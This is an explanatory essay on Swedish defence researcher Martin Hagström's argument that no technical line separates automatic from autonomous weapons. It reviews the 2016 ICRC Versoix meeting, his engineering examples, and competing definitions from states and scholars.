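# Martin Hagström on the characteristics and definition of autonomous weapon systems

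## Who is Martin Hagström, and what question was he answering?

Martin Hagström is a Swedish researcher in autonomous systems at the Swedish Defence Research Agency (Totalförsvarets forskningsinstitut, FOI). He works on unmanned vehicles and on weapons. Since at least 2014 he has taken part in the debate on autonomous weapon systems, which are roughly weapons that find and attack targets by themselves once a person has switched them on. Hagström holds that no technical line separates automatic weapons from autonomous ones, because people use "autonomous" for automation that is more complex or less familiar. He therefore thinks rules should address how reliable a weapon is, how well people can control it and how armed forces use it.

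He made this case in March 2016 at a meeting of government officials and independent experts in Versoix, near Geneva. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation behind the Geneva Conventions, hosted the meeting and brought a working definition of autonomous weapons to it. Hagström spoke in the session that discussed this definition.

### An engineer inside weapons research

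The Government Offices of Sweden, in *Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI)*, describe the agency's work as research, the development of methods and technology, and inquiries for the "total defence", the Swedish term for military and civil defence together. Hagström's background is in autonomous systems, navigation and control, according to a speaker's biography on the conference site Navy Leaders. Engineers in this field work on how a machine determines its position and steers itself. Their work includes building autopilots, and many of Hagström's examples come from this field. He also researches the regulation of unmanned vehicles and autonomous weapons, and the law that applies to them.

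He also helps plan research. The notes on contributors in Boulanin's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019) describe him as programme manager for weapons and protection at FOI, supporting the Swedish Armed Forces' research planning in that area. The Navy Leaders biography lists a similar role for unmanned vehicles and autonomous systems. He therefore writes about limits on weapons from inside a weapons research programme, with the knowledge, and presumably the interests, of someone in that position.

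His title varies a little from source to source. The best-supported current one is deputy research director, though the last dated confirmation of it is from 2019. Stockholm University's *Can robots implement the Geneva Conventions*, the notice of a seminar in November 2014, lists him as research director. At Versoix he was deputy research director, and three months later he signed an article as *forskningsledare* (research leader) in FOI's division for defence and security systems. Some of the variation may come from translation. Boulanin's 2019 volume and the undated Navy Leaders biography both call him deputy research director. Hagström's *On the challenges of research* (2025), a set of slides for a naval technology conference, places him at FOI in February 2025 without a title. The slides are about how to choose and carry out military research, with autonomous underwater vehicles as one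 of the examples.

Hagström's part in the weapons debate began in Sweden. At the 2014 seminar in Stockholm he shared a panel with Lieutenant Colonel Lars Olsson of the Swedish Armed Forces' headquarters, a counsellor from the foreign ministry, a lawyer from the armed forces and a lawyer from the Swedish Red Cross. Olsson also went with him to Versoix. Hagström was later one of three peer reviewers of *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). He and Olsson are both listed as members of the Swedish working group behind FRND's *Dödliga autonoma vapensystem* (2020), a report on lethal autonomous weapons from a government delegation on international law and disarmament.

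### Why states began to discuss autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapon systems mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts or prohibits weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its rules on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, are in attached protocols. States can add protocols to cover new kinds of weapons that concern them.

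The CCW is part of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Three rules of that law recur throughout the debate. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan or carry out an attack to take feasible steps to spare civilians. *Laws on LAWS (Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems)*, an article in a Swedish journal, lists a fourth principle, which bans weapons and methods that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering.

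All of these rules depend on someone who judges a situation and can answer for that judgement. The organisers of the Stockholm seminar summed up the difficulty as whether an autonomous weapon can accurately distinguish civilians from combatants, and who is responsible for what it does.

These questions soon reached the United Nations. The Stop Killer Robots campaign, which seeks a ban, started in 2013. Hagström wrote in a 2016 Swedish article that its members expect armies to use autonomous weapons in breach of international law, and expect the weapons to raise tension between states and set off an arms race. He also reported the opposite view, that automation and precision should reduce danger to civilians and human error. The topic first came up in the UN Human Rights Council. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Keeping Control* (2021), CCW member states then decided at their 2013 meeting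 to hold a four-day informal meeting of experts in 2014.

The mandate concerned "emerging technologies" in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems, and LAWS became the standard name in the talks. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, after which states set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts to continue the work.

### What a definition would decide

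By the spring of 2016, government experts in the talks broadly agreed that people must keep "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective" control over weapons, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the report of the Versoix meeting. They were much less clear about what kind of control was needed, or how much, and they had not agreed on what an autonomous weapon was.

The gap mattered because a definition determines which weapons a rule would cover. If states had banned autonomous weapons in 2016 and defined them as machines that set their own goals, the ban would probably have covered nothing in any arsenal. If they had defined them as any weapon that selects and strikes a target without further human action, it would have covered equipment that many of them already owned.

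The ICRC's background paper for Versoix gives an idea of how much existing equipment has some autonomy. Ships and bases have guns and interceptors that detect an incoming missile by radar, estimate its path and fire at it without a further command. At least 30 states had such systems, and some had been in use since the 1980s. Certain missiles, such as the American AIM-120 air-to-air missile, the British Brimstone and the Norwegian Naval Strike Missile, fly to a designated area and only there use radar and stored target signatures to choose what to hit. The paper also lists loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target, and torpedoes with active acoustic sensors.

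Sweden had such weapons of its own. The paper names STRIX, a Swedish mortar round that selects its target after launch, and the BONUS artillery projectile, a joint project with France. A broad definition of LAWS could therefore cover weapons that Swedish industry had already built, which made the question a practical one for a Swedish defence researcher. But according to FRND's account of the Swedish delegation's first report on LAWS, also from 2016, the working group treated them as weapons of the future and had no established definition to use.

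### The meeting at Versoix

The ICRC had held its first expert meeting on the subject in March 2014, shortly before the CCW talks opened. It held the second on 15 and 16 March 2016 at a hotel in Versoix, again shortly before a CCW meeting, the third meeting of experts, which began in Geneva on 11 April. Representatives of 20 states attended, including the United States, Russia, China, Israel, India, the United Kingdom and France. Fourteen individual experts in robotics, law, policy and ethics also attended.

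Hagström, who was not one of the 14, came as one of Sweden's government experts, along with Olsson and a disarmament officer from the Swedish mission in Geneva.

The programme had six sessions. The first covered the defining characteristics of autonomous weapons. Participants then went through existing weapons type by type before turning to emerging technology. The second day continued with legal and ethical implications, human control, and possible ways for states to respond. The ICRC spent so long on existing weapons because, it argued, autonomy was growing gradually, so experience with weapons already in use could help to show where the limits should lie.

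Knut Dörmann, head of the ICRC's legal division, chaired the first session. The speakers were Hagström, Lieutenant Colonel Alan Schuller, a military lawyer at the US Naval War College, and Neil Davison, a scientific and policy adviser at the ICRC. The organisers had given them five questions: which features make a weapon system autonomous, what distinguishes such a system from other weapons, which functions matter most, whether automation and autonomy differ in those functions, and what definition the meeting would use. Davison presented the answer to the last question. Hagström's contribution mainly concerns the second and fourth, and he answered the fourth by saying that automation and autonomy do not differ in those functions.

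### The ICRC's working definition

Participants received the ICRC's definition before they arrived, in a background paper by Davison and his colleague Gilles Giacca. The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon system as any weapon system with autonomy in its "critical functions", meaning that it can both select and attack targets without human intervention. Selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target. Attacking includes any use of force against the target, whether it neutralises, damages or destroys it.

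Human intervention here means intervention after a person has switched the weapon on or launched it. From then on, its sensors and programming do work that a human operator would ordinarily control directly. The definition excludes a drone whose pilot picks the target and fires by remote control, no matter how much of the flying the drone does itself. On a strict reading, it also excludes a sentry gun that detects an intruder and then waits for a distant operator's permission to shoot. If new software let the same gun shoot without waiting for permission, the definition would include it.

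The test is the human's role, however sophisticated the machine. Some states and experts distinguished "highly automated" weapons from "fully autonomous" ones, reserving the second term for machines that set their own goals or even learn and adapt. The ICRC deliberately put both under one heading because it held that they raise the same core questions. Can the weapon select and attack targets in compliance with humanitarian law in the circumstances its users intend it for? If an attack appears to break the law, can a person or state be held accountable? Is it ethically acceptable to let a weapon select and attack targets at all? The answers might be very different for a missile-defence gun and an imagined robot soldier.

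The ICRC meant this wording to set a scope for discussion wide enough to include existing weapons, even those that raise no particular legal problem. It said explicitly that it was not proposing the wording as the basis of a prohibition or as a step in developing new law. Some participants still found it too broad, especially if states meant to regulate. Their worry is understandable, because the ICRC, which convened the discussion, had already called on states to set limits on autonomy in weapons. But a wide scope for discussion does not commit anyone to an equally wide ban, and it would be a mistake to read Hagström's talk as a reply to a proposal for one.

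### The record of what Hagström said

The meeting took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but forbids them to reveal who said it. The ICRC's summary therefore attributes remarks to "one speaker" or "another participant" rather than to named people. Several remarks in its account of the first session sound very like Hagström. For instance, one speaker suggested thinking of an autonomous weapon as a system with a high degree of automation in software-controlled functions that are critical to safety. That speaker was probably Hagström, but the summary doesn't confirm it.

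The ICRC printed Hagström's own three-page summary in a separate part of the report, under his name and the title "Characteristics of autonomous weapon systems". It is the central statement of his position. Speakers supplied these summaries on their own responsibility, so the text commits neither the ICRC nor the Swedish government. It may also differ from what he said at the meeting, since some speakers added material they had not presented.

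Three later sources add to the Versoix text. One is *Mördarrobotar eller vapen som kan fatta etiska beslut* ("Killer robots or weapons that can make ethical decisions"), an article for general readers that Hagström published in June 2016 on a Swedish website about human security. It repeats much of the Versoix text and adds more about the responsibility of the commander who uses a weapon.

On 10 April 2018, Hagström spoke about the legal review of new weapons at a side event in Geneva, which SIPRI held during that month's session of the Group of Governmental Experts. Digital Watch's *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies* (2018) is a short report of the event by someone else, so its phrasing is weaker evidence of his views than anything published under his name.

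The last is his chapter on machine learning and autonomous systems in Boulanin's 2019 volume, which grew out of a SIPRI workshop the year before. The volume is about nuclear risk, but Hagström's chapter covers military systems in general and gives his fullest technical account of how an autonomous system works. Three years after Versoix, his answer to the ICRC's fourth question had not changed. He wrote that the difference between automatic and autonomous systems is "mainly semantic".

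## How does Hagström explain what makes a machine autonomous?

Hagström bases his view that the difference is mainly semantic on how these machines work, and he begins with the words people use for them. In his summary in the ICRC report, he notes that "autonomous" suggests self-government and decision-making. Because weapons kill people, anyone who hears of an autonomous weapon is likely to ask whether it will make life-and-death decisions. Hagström thinks this language causes confusion.

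### Human words for machines that compute

Hagström writes that computers' results, however amazing, come from calculation. He gives "learning", "autonomy" and "decisions" as examples of words that mean something completely different for a machine than for a person. He calls this use of language anthropomorphic, meaning that it gives human attributes to things that are not human. In his Swedish article, he adds reasoning and judging to the list, and explains that a machine's "decision" is the result of calculations on a quantified description of its surroundings.

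He admits that such words are common and often practical, but objects that they lead people to expect abilities that machines may not have. He also connects them with fears familiar from science fiction, such as Philip K. Dick's *Second Variety* (1953), in which self-learning weapons come to threaten all of humanity. He still uses such a word himself when he writes that an autopilot must "understand" how an aircraft behaves, though he puts it in quotation marks and explains that he means a description, which can be mathematical.

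Hagström's point about language clarifies what the machine does, but it does not remove the moral worry, because we can state that worry without describing the machine in human terms. The worry is that after launch, a calculation determines which vehicle or person the weapon hits, and nobody considers that particular target. Hagström's answer concerns what people do before they use the weapon.

### What engineers mean by "unexpected"

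Hagström writes that in engineering, an autonomous system is one that can act in an unknown environment or handle unexpected events without direct influence from an operator. Engineers call an event unexpected if they have not foreseen it in detail, so the definition does not require a machine that can cope with anything. For example, the builders of a self-driving car do not know exactly how every road bends, but they know that roads bend and have allowed for this in the car's model. The model describes the environment and how the machine and the environment affect each other, and the machine uses it to compute what to do.

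Hagström's main example is the aircraft autopilot. Its designers didn't know when a gust would push the aircraft's nose down or how strong the gust would be, but they knew that gusts occur. They made the autopilot's model cover gusts, along with changes in the aircraft's load and centre of gravity.

The model also relates actions to reactions. Turning up the elevator, a movable surface that controls climb and descent, makes the aircraft go up, and turning the rudder left makes it go left. The model also includes gravity, wind and the rotation of the Earth. The autopilot can therefore compute how far to move the elevator to bring the nose back after a gust, even though no engineer specified a response to that particular gust.

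An autopilot meets the engineering definition of an autonomous system, but Hagström points out that people today consider piloting an aircraft simple automation.

### Why he finds no boundary

He explains this mismatch by how people choose between the two words. They tend to call a single function "automatic" and an assembly of several automatic functions "autonomous". They also tend to call technology they know well "automatic" and new automation "autonomous". A machine can gain functions one at a time, with no obvious point at which the name should change. People can also get used to a device that stays the same, so familiarity isn't a property of the machine.

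Machines that could operate on their own existed long before the debate about autonomous weapons began, which gives his explanation some support. Engineers in the First World War developed aerial torpedoes, early guided missiles that flew from one point on the ground to another and were, in his words, "completely autonomous" after launch. In his chapter in Boulanin's 2019 volume, he adds the example of a car that drove itself along Italian motorways in 1998.

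Some of his Swedish colleagues have adopted this usage. *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Musco Eklund, 2020), a master's project that Hagström helped supervise at FOI, defines such a weapon as one with "a high level of autonomy, or many automated functions", which it can perform without direct human involvement. The FRND working group went further and wrote that only philosophy and political science distinguish "autonomous" from "automatic".

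That is an overstatement, because some technical bodies do distinguish automated systems from autonomous ones. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, describes an automated system as one governed by "prescriptive rules that permit no deviations". Anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do. The board says an autonomous system puts together and chooses among different courses of action to reach a goal, using its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, also objects that people often confuse automatic weapons with autonomous ones. It describes automatic weapons as performing specific functions in sequence against selected categories of targets, without being able to deviate.

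A machine that steps through a fixed sequence differs from one that compares several routes before taking one, but this distinction is hard to apply. An autopilot has fixed rules, but its actions depend on wind that nobody predicted. Software built by machine learning usually has fixed rules too once it is in use. iPRAW's *Focus on Computational Methods in the Context of LAWS* (2017), a report by an international panel of experts on the regulation of autonomous weapons, explains that developers normally "freeze" a program after training it. From then on it behaves deterministically, so the same input gives the same output.

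If "no deviation" is the test, a frozen program counts as automated, however complex it is. One could still call it autonomous because nobody can understand its rules, but then the label would depend on how well people understand the machine, which is close to what Hagström says.

Dimitri Scheftelowitsch, who wrote another engineering chapter in Boulanin's volume, also finds the distinction between automation and autonomy "fuzzy at best". He observes that people often define automation as performing simple, easily defined tasks, and that technical progress keeps adding to the tasks that are easy to define. At Versoix, all three speakers in Hagström's session agreed that no clear line separates automated weapons from autonomous ones.

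### From sensors to actuators

The 2019 chapter illustrates the argument with a diagram of a generic autonomous system, which has four parts connected in a loop through the environment.

The process starts with sensors, which on an aircraft measure physical conditions such as air pressure, acceleration and magnetic fields. The system uses these readings and its mathematical model to compute its state, which includes its speed, altitude, direction and other quantities that relate it to its surroundings. The model of an aircraft includes the forces from the air, the engine and gravity, and typically the aircraft's position relative to the Earth, which the system can calculate from satellite signals.

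A component that Hagström calls the "decision" calculator (the quotation marks are his) then calculates the next action. Actuators, the parts that move something, carry it out by turning a rudder or opening a throttle. This changes the system's relation to its environment, the sensors take new readings, and the loop starts again.

Hagström uses the same diagram for drones, for weapons and for decision-support systems, which analyse data and propose actions to an operator.

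FRND's report gives a simpler example, the adaptive cruise control in a modern car. The system's sensors measure the car's speed and the distance to the car in front. Its model relates speed and distance to braking and acceleration. If the car in front is 40 metres away and the gap is shrinking by 5 metres a second, the cars will collide in eight seconds at that rate, and the system can compute how hard to brake.

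Hagström defines a system's design space, or "universe", as the conditions that its model covers. For the cruise control, these might be dry and wet roads at ordinary speeds, with other vehicles ahead. He argues that every autonomous system has a model and therefore a design space.

Cruise control and a homing missile both fit this diagram. The missile has more elaborate sensors, a larger model and a far more dangerous effect on its environment, but no part of the loop is unique to "autonomous" machines. This is the best technical reason for calling the difference semantic. It is a weaker reply to the Defense Science Board, because the Board's distinction concerns what happens inside the calculator, which the diagram shows as a single box.

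### Models from equations and models from data

Hagström calls a model explicit when engineers write it as equations, as they do for an aircraft, where they know the physical laws and can calculate the forces. A model is implicit when they derive it from data by machine learning, which he describes as a collective name for statistical methods of finding structures in data. An implicit model may work well, but it can be a "black box" that nobody understands in every detail.

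In 2019 he thought the methods suited different problems. Machine learning had proved less useful than equations where engineers understand the design space and can describe it mathematically, but it suited problems with a great deal of data and no concise description. His military example is target recognition. Nobody can write an equation for what a tank looks like from every angle and in every light, but a program can extract patterns from many pictures of tanks. He also saw uses for machine learning in sorting drone video, supporting decisions, and detecting anomalies, where a program derives a pattern of normal data and picks out whatever differs from it.

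Hagström counts "machine learning" among the misleading human terms applied to machines. The iPRAW panel, which did not include him, made the same complaint and suggested "data-driven" instead. In the most discussed form of the technique, people label examples with the right answers, and the program adjusts its internal numbers to fit them. Developers then test the program on other examples without giving it the labels. A good score shows that the program handles similar data well, but its performance in the field depends on how closely the data there resemble the test data.

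### Outside the design space

Hagström writes that when an unforeseen event puts a system outside its design space, its response is by definition unpredictable. For example, if damage to an aircraft's tail changes what the elevator does and the designers did not allow for this, the autopilot keeps computing from a description of the aircraft that is no longer accurate. The result might be good or bad from a human point of view, but nobody can predict which.

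iPRAW gives an example with a learned model. Developers train a program to classify North American birds, and someone then uses it on penguins in Antarctica. A larger or more accurate set of North American pictures would not help, because the program would still have no data on anything like a penguin.

If the design space is whatever the model covers, then the model gives no guidance beyond it "by definition". But a commander cannot learn from this how often a weapon will leave its design space, or where the edge is. When the model consists of equations, engineers can often state its assumptions, such as a range of speeds or loads. The edge can be much harder to find for a learned model, because it depends on what was in the data.

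A system does not always behave well inside its design space either. According to iPRAW, statistical methods have only a certain probability of being correct, even on the kind of data they were trained on.

Scheftelowitsch gives an example of how hard it can be to describe an environment well enough. The German driving theory test includes a picture of a residential street with a ball on the road. The ball takes up very little of the picture, but a human driver knows that a child may run after it. Two scenes can therefore look nearly identical to a camera and still call for different driving. The example suggests why it is difficult to enlarge the design space so that engineers foresee as much as possible, which Hagström sees as an engineering challenge.

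### The Phalanx and the empty sea

Hagström's most detailed weapon example, for which he cites SIPRI's survey, is the Phalanx, an American gun that defends ships against missiles at close range. Like other missile-defence guns, it can fire without a further command. Crews need this automatic mode because threats come in too fast for manual control.

The Phalanx has a narrow purpose and a small design space, and things outside that space may enter its surroundings. Hagström describes elaborate procedures that the crew must follow before switching the system on. To use it safely, they must make sure that there are no objects or vehicles nearby that it could mistake for enemy targets. In effect, people make the environment fit the model. They exercise control mostly in advance, through analysis, strict protocols and the choice of when and where to use the gun. FRND adds that a commander always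 makes the decision to switch on the automatic mode of such air-defence systems.

The ICRC's summary of the Versoix meeting describes a land-based relative of the Phalanx that American forces use to protect bases against rockets and mortar rounds. Its computer receives constant updates on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and uses them to set the zones where the system will fire. Operators can switch it off at any time. The speaker who presented it said there had been no reports of collateral damage in 11 years. This account comes from a user of the weapon, but it suggests that careful limits can work when the targets are airborne objects.

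They may work less well elsewhere. iPRAW was sceptical of "boxed autonomy", which means confining an autonomous weapon to a particular area and time. Civilians may enter the box after the weapon has started, or soldiers inside it may surrender, and the panel did not think existing methods could detect such changes reliably. Soldiers who send a weapon into a town may not have as good a view of the area as a ship's crew has of the sea and sky around it.

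In 2019 Hagström wrote that operators can find a system with many automated functions hard to understand, so control may fail even with people in charge. He noted that automated modes had already caused fatal accidents, citing a study of the American Patriot air-defence missile.

### Machine learning in weapons

In the same chapter, he wrote that machine learning was "not yet commonly used in weapon systems". Many research programmes were working with it, but there was a gap between experimental tools and the weapons in service. He gave several reasons to expect difficulty.

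One problem Hagström raised was verification. Weapons can cause accidents if people use them in situations the designers did not foresee, so developers work conservatively and test at length. It is hard to show that a black-box system will behave as it should, because nobody can trace how it reaches its results.

Another difficulty was a shortage of data. Developers of a self-driving car can have someone drive it by hand while its sensors record the roads. For a new weapon, there may be no such recordings, and realistic experiments may be impractical. Simulations can produce data, but only within the limits of their underlying model, so any situation the designers left out will also be missing from the training data.

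He also described a conflict over predictability. A commander has to foresee what a weapon will do in order to use force with the discrimination and precaution that humanitarian law requires, but an enemy who can foresee it too may be able to deceive the weapon. iPRAW had called this a paradox two years earlier, and had added that an opponent might exploit the training data. Ideally, a weapon would be predictable only to its owner, but Hagström doubted that this would be easy to ensure in a complex system. He concluded that it was not obvious that methods such as machine learning would be useful in weapons.

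His description of weapons in service is now out of date. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds significant progress in partial autonomy, particularly in aircraft. It still calls fully autonomous warfare an aspiration and describes human oversight as critical in decisions to engage.

Nordic Defence Sector's *Drones change the conditions in ground combat* summarises a report by FOI, Hagström's agency, that covers Russian production plans for 2025. In the report, FOI expected both Ukraine and Russia to start using drones with autonomous targeting on a larger scale from the autumn.

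Some systems may have gone further. According to New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry described a test two years earlier with drones set to destroy anything in a given area. The account comes from one person, so it is weaker evidence than a documented programme would be.

These accounts do not explain how the software works. But recognising a target in a camera image is the task Hagström thought machine learning was well suited to, so many of the new drones probably contain learned models. The shortage of data has probably eased too, at least in Ukraine, where both sides constantly use drones for reconnaissance and damage assessment.

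The speed of development is more relevant to his doubts. Hagström had described long and conservative testing, but FOI found that going from design to operational use now takes weeks. Armies at war evidently accept less testing than he thought weapons needed, so their use of these drones does not show that anyone has learned how to verify them.

Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that a Swedish drone bombed a target it had selected, using a map that people had drawn. The headline uses the kind of language Hagström objects to. In his terms, a program computed which object to strike from sensor readings and a model, and people had supplied part of the program's description of the world. If the map also confined the drone to ground that those people had checked, they did much the same for it as a ship's crew does for the Phalanx.

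## Why does he reject a technical definition, and is he right?

A state that wants to limit such drones has to write down which weapons the limit covers. Hagström doubts that anyone can do this in technical terms. His argument, assembled from his summary in the ICRC report, goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers make a system "autonomous" by adding automated functions, and there is no particular function at which the name has to change.
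2. The "level" of autonomy has no good definition, and it depends on the system and the situation.
3. Weapons that are autonomous after launch have existed for more than a century.
4. It is therefore difficult to imagine a technical criterion that separates an acceptable level of automation from an unacceptable level of autonomy.

"Difficult to imagine" is close to Hagström's own cautious wording. He goes a little further in his Swedish article of June 2016, where he says it is difficult, if not impossible, to describe how LAWS differ from existing autonomous weapons such as missiles. He thinks a technical definition is probably unworkable.

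The conclusion does not strictly follow. Even if autonomy is old and grows gradually, states could pick a point on that scale and forbid everything beyond it. Hagström also needs to show that any such point would be arbitrary or impossible to apply, and for that he has to rely mostly on his remarks about levels.

### From the aerial torpedo to the guided missile

Hagström writes that engineers built aerial torpedoes in the First World War and developed guided missiles further in the Second. Most states today, he says, own weapons with a high degree of automation or self-guidance. If "autonomous" only means that a weapon operates by itself after launch, a ban on autonomous weapons would cover a large part of the world's arsenals.

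But an aerial torpedo navigated by itself to a point that somebody had chosen, and did not select a target. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), a primer from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), argues that states are unlikely to worry much about a weapon that finds its own way, but may care a great deal about how it chooses among targets once it arrives.

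The Swedish-French BONUS projectile is a better example for Hagström's purpose. As Musco Eklund explains, it releases two submunitions over a chosen area. Each one detonates if its sensors detect an object that matches a stored target profile, and otherwise destroys itself. Nobody can call off the attack once the projectile is fired. People control it beforehand by choosing the area, programming the profile, checking the weather and calculating the trajectory. BONUS selects and attacks targets in the ICRC's sense, but Musco Eklund counts it among uncontroversial weapons.

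### Can there be a high degree of something without levels?

Hagström writes of weapons with a "high degree of automation" while denying that levels of autonomy are well defined. This is consistent if he only means that some weapons are more automated than others. A missile that finds its own target is more automated than one a gunner steers all the way, and we can see this without a scale. But the comparison fails when two weapons automate different things. If one drone needs a pilot but recognises tanks by itself, and another flies alone for hours but needs a person to pick each target, it isn't clear which is more automated.

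Some data from the same year support him here. Conn (2016), in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons*, describes a database in which the researcher Heather Roff recorded whether each of 284 weapon systems had any of about 20 capabilities, such as homing or target identification. She grouped the capabilities into three indices: self-mobility (moving unaided), self-direction (identifying targets) and self-determination (setting goals, planning and communicating). Most "smart" weapons scored high on mobility and direction, but few had any self-determination.

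Degrees of autonomy can be counted, but Roff needed three scales to do it, and someone would have to decide how to weight them before assigning an overall level. A regulator could avoid this problem by limiting a single capability, such as setting goals. Hagström's remark about levels is a much weaker objection to such a limit.

Similar wording suggests that Hagström may have been the unnamed Versoix speaker who defined autonomous weapons by a high degree of automation. Both the speaker and Hagström's own text describe safety-critical systems as ones that can cause danger, harm or even death if they malfunction, and both say that the level of autonomy depends on circumstances. The other two speakers in the session took different approaches. The speaker's phrase is useful as a description, but it would not work in a treaty because nobody could say what counts as a "high degree".

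### Rules for dangerous machines

Hagström would rather regulate weapons as safety-critical systems, the way states already regulate aircraft, nuclear power and railways. He observes that a complex system seldom fails for a single reason. Many people develop it over a long period, others manufacture it, and often a different organisation operates it, so investigators may be unable to trace an accident to one fault or one person. Lawmakers and standards bodies therefore set requirements in advance, and developers have to analyse the technology, its intended use and how people might misuse it.

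For weapons, Hagström suggests requirements on reliability, development procedures, doctrine and training, which would apply whatever technology the weapon uses. They also fit his account of how armed forces make decisions. Machines can respond within fractions of a second, which improves a weapon's performance but conflicts with the demand for human control. Hagström points out that soldiers have never had enough time to analyse every situation in combat. Armed forces therefore prepare decisions on force through doctrine and rules of engagement, and more complex weapons need more of this preparation.

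Hagström says more about responsibility in the Swedish article. Hundreds or thousands of people may have written a weapon's software, and he argues that nobody can single out one of them afterwards as its maker. People must therefore agree beforehand on how the weapon should work and where it may be used. The decision over life and death is made by the commander who decides to use the weapon. The commander has to assess the risks and likely consequences, which requires a good understanding of the system. More complex systems demand more of their users.

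This answers who is legally responsible, but the commander may be unable to meet that responsibility. If even its developers cannot explain a learned model, more training for the commander may not provide the understanding that Hagström requires. By Hagström's own principles, the commander should then either not use the weapon or use it only where its behaviour is well tested.

His comparison with civilian technology may also lead to stricter rules than he lists. The ICRC (2019) noted that industry standards for autopilots, industrial robots and self-driving cars set strict requirements for human supervision and the ability to intervene and switch the machine off, or else for a fail-safe. BONUS allows no intervention, though its self-destruct mechanism is arguably a fail-safe.

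Weapons also differ from trains because they are meant to cause harm. A weapon that reliably hits every vehicle in an area is unlawful to use if some of the vehicles are ambulances. A reliable weapon therefore still needs someone to judge the target area, which is why the commander matters so much in Hagström's scheme. Even good procedures leave some risk. One speaker at Versoix said the Patriot air-defence system had apparently caused two friendly-fire incidents in 13 engagements during one period of operations.

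In the same article, Hagström says it is impossible to ban the development of AI. He asks how anyone would set a limit, and why we should have reached it today rather than passed it already. This is a reasonable doubt about banning a general technology, but the Stop Killer Robots campaign wants to ban weapons. States have restricted weapons before without giving up the science behind them, and UNIDIR cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a case where they regulated materials with civilian uses. UNIDIR also warns that such controls are less likely to succeed here, because the technology is widespread and much of it is in private hands.

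### Definitions based on what people do

Hagström complained in 2016 that several participants in the debate benefited from the lack of clarity. UNIDIR similarly expects supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to prefer definitions that serve their aims. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, found 12 definitions from states and international organisations.

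The ICRC's definition avoids levels of autonomy because it depends on the human role. The price is that it covers many existing missiles.

The US Department of Defense uses a similar test in its 2012 directive 3000.09. The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, the weapon can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. If an operator has selected the targets, or specific groups of targets, the weapon is semi-autonomous. The department wrote the directive for its own developers and commanders to ensure that people could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", so it makes sense for the test to depend on who selects the target.

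Both definitions depend on the word "select", and Roff objected that it is unclear whether this includes detecting a target. According to UNIDIR, hardly any weapon selects its own targets if people do so when they fill its library of target signatures, but many do if selecting means picking one object out of several. A commander could also name "vehicles" as the target group and so make a very independent weapon count as semi-autonomous. A definition based on the human role therefore removes the problem of levels but leaves a smaller problem of the same kind, about how precisely a person must describe a target to have chosen it.

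### The British threshold and Schuller's test

Britain's definition was much stricter. In its statements from 2016 to 2018, a system counted as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction" and use that understanding to decide on suitable action. The 2016 statement added that the system would have to understand what a commander wants and why. UNIDIR credits this approach with being forward-looking about how people and AI might work together in battle. The approach also sharply distinguishes autonomous systems from automated ones, which follow preset rules.

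Taddeo and Blanchard object that such a threshold leaves out the weapons that states are actually building. Britain could say that it had no plans to develop autonomous weapons while leaving its own work unrestricted. They also thought in 2022 that AI was very unlikely to acquire these abilities. That now looks less certain, because people routinely use AI agents that turn a general instruction into a detailed plan. Whether these agents "understand" the instruction is a separate question, and UNIDIR found it unclear how anyone would test a weapon for this. Hagström's complaint about using human words for machines matters in practice here, because a rule that relied on the word "understand" would give inspectors nothing definite to check.

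Schuller, the American military lawyer at Versoix, proposed looking instead at which parts of a decision people hand over to a machine, and in what combination. His test is whether people can still reasonably predict that the weapon will comply with humanitarian law. If they cannot, the weapon is potentially "unlawfully autonomous".

This test does not require everything about the weapon to be predictable. A machine may choose its own route, for example, if the route does not affect compliance with the law. Schuller defends a standard of reasonable prediction because a lower standard would let people blame computers for violations and a higher one would be unrealistic in war.

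This is close to Hagström's position, except that it uses a legal standard where he uses engineering requirements. The standard is also hard to apply in advance. In the discussion, one speaker recalled the battle of Fallujah in 2004, where US Marines had a split second to tell civilians from combatants. He or she admitted that it might never be possible to predict how a machine would handle this.

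### A technical line after all?

Taddeo and Blanchard contradict Hagström. They argue that computer science does clearly distinguish automatic from autonomous systems, based on their internal states. A system's internal states are its configuration while it performs an operation, which in a neural network includes the values and weights at a given moment. They call a system autonomous if it can change these states without another agent's direct intervention. A landmine is automatic because it only reacts to a trigger. Software can count as autonomous whether it follows fixed rules or learns.

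If Taddeo and Blanchard are right, Hagström goes too far when he says that there is no technical difference. But their definition draws the line in the wrong place to help a regulator. It separates landmines from guided missiles, while the dispute is about which of the more capable weapons are acceptable. Even an ordinary autopilot probably counts as autonomous under it, because it can keep updating its estimate of the aircraft's position between sensor readings. Taddeo and Blanchard call their definition value-neutral and leave it to ethics, policy and law to decide which combinations of autonomy, adaptability and control to permit.

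They also discuss adaptability, a system's ability to change the rules by which it moves from one state to another. This could be more useful to a regulator. UNIDIR notes that a weapon that keeps learning after deployment is no longer the system its developers tested. States could therefore forbid weapons whose targeting software changes itself in the field. Inspectors with access to the software could check for this, and the reason for the rule would be clear.

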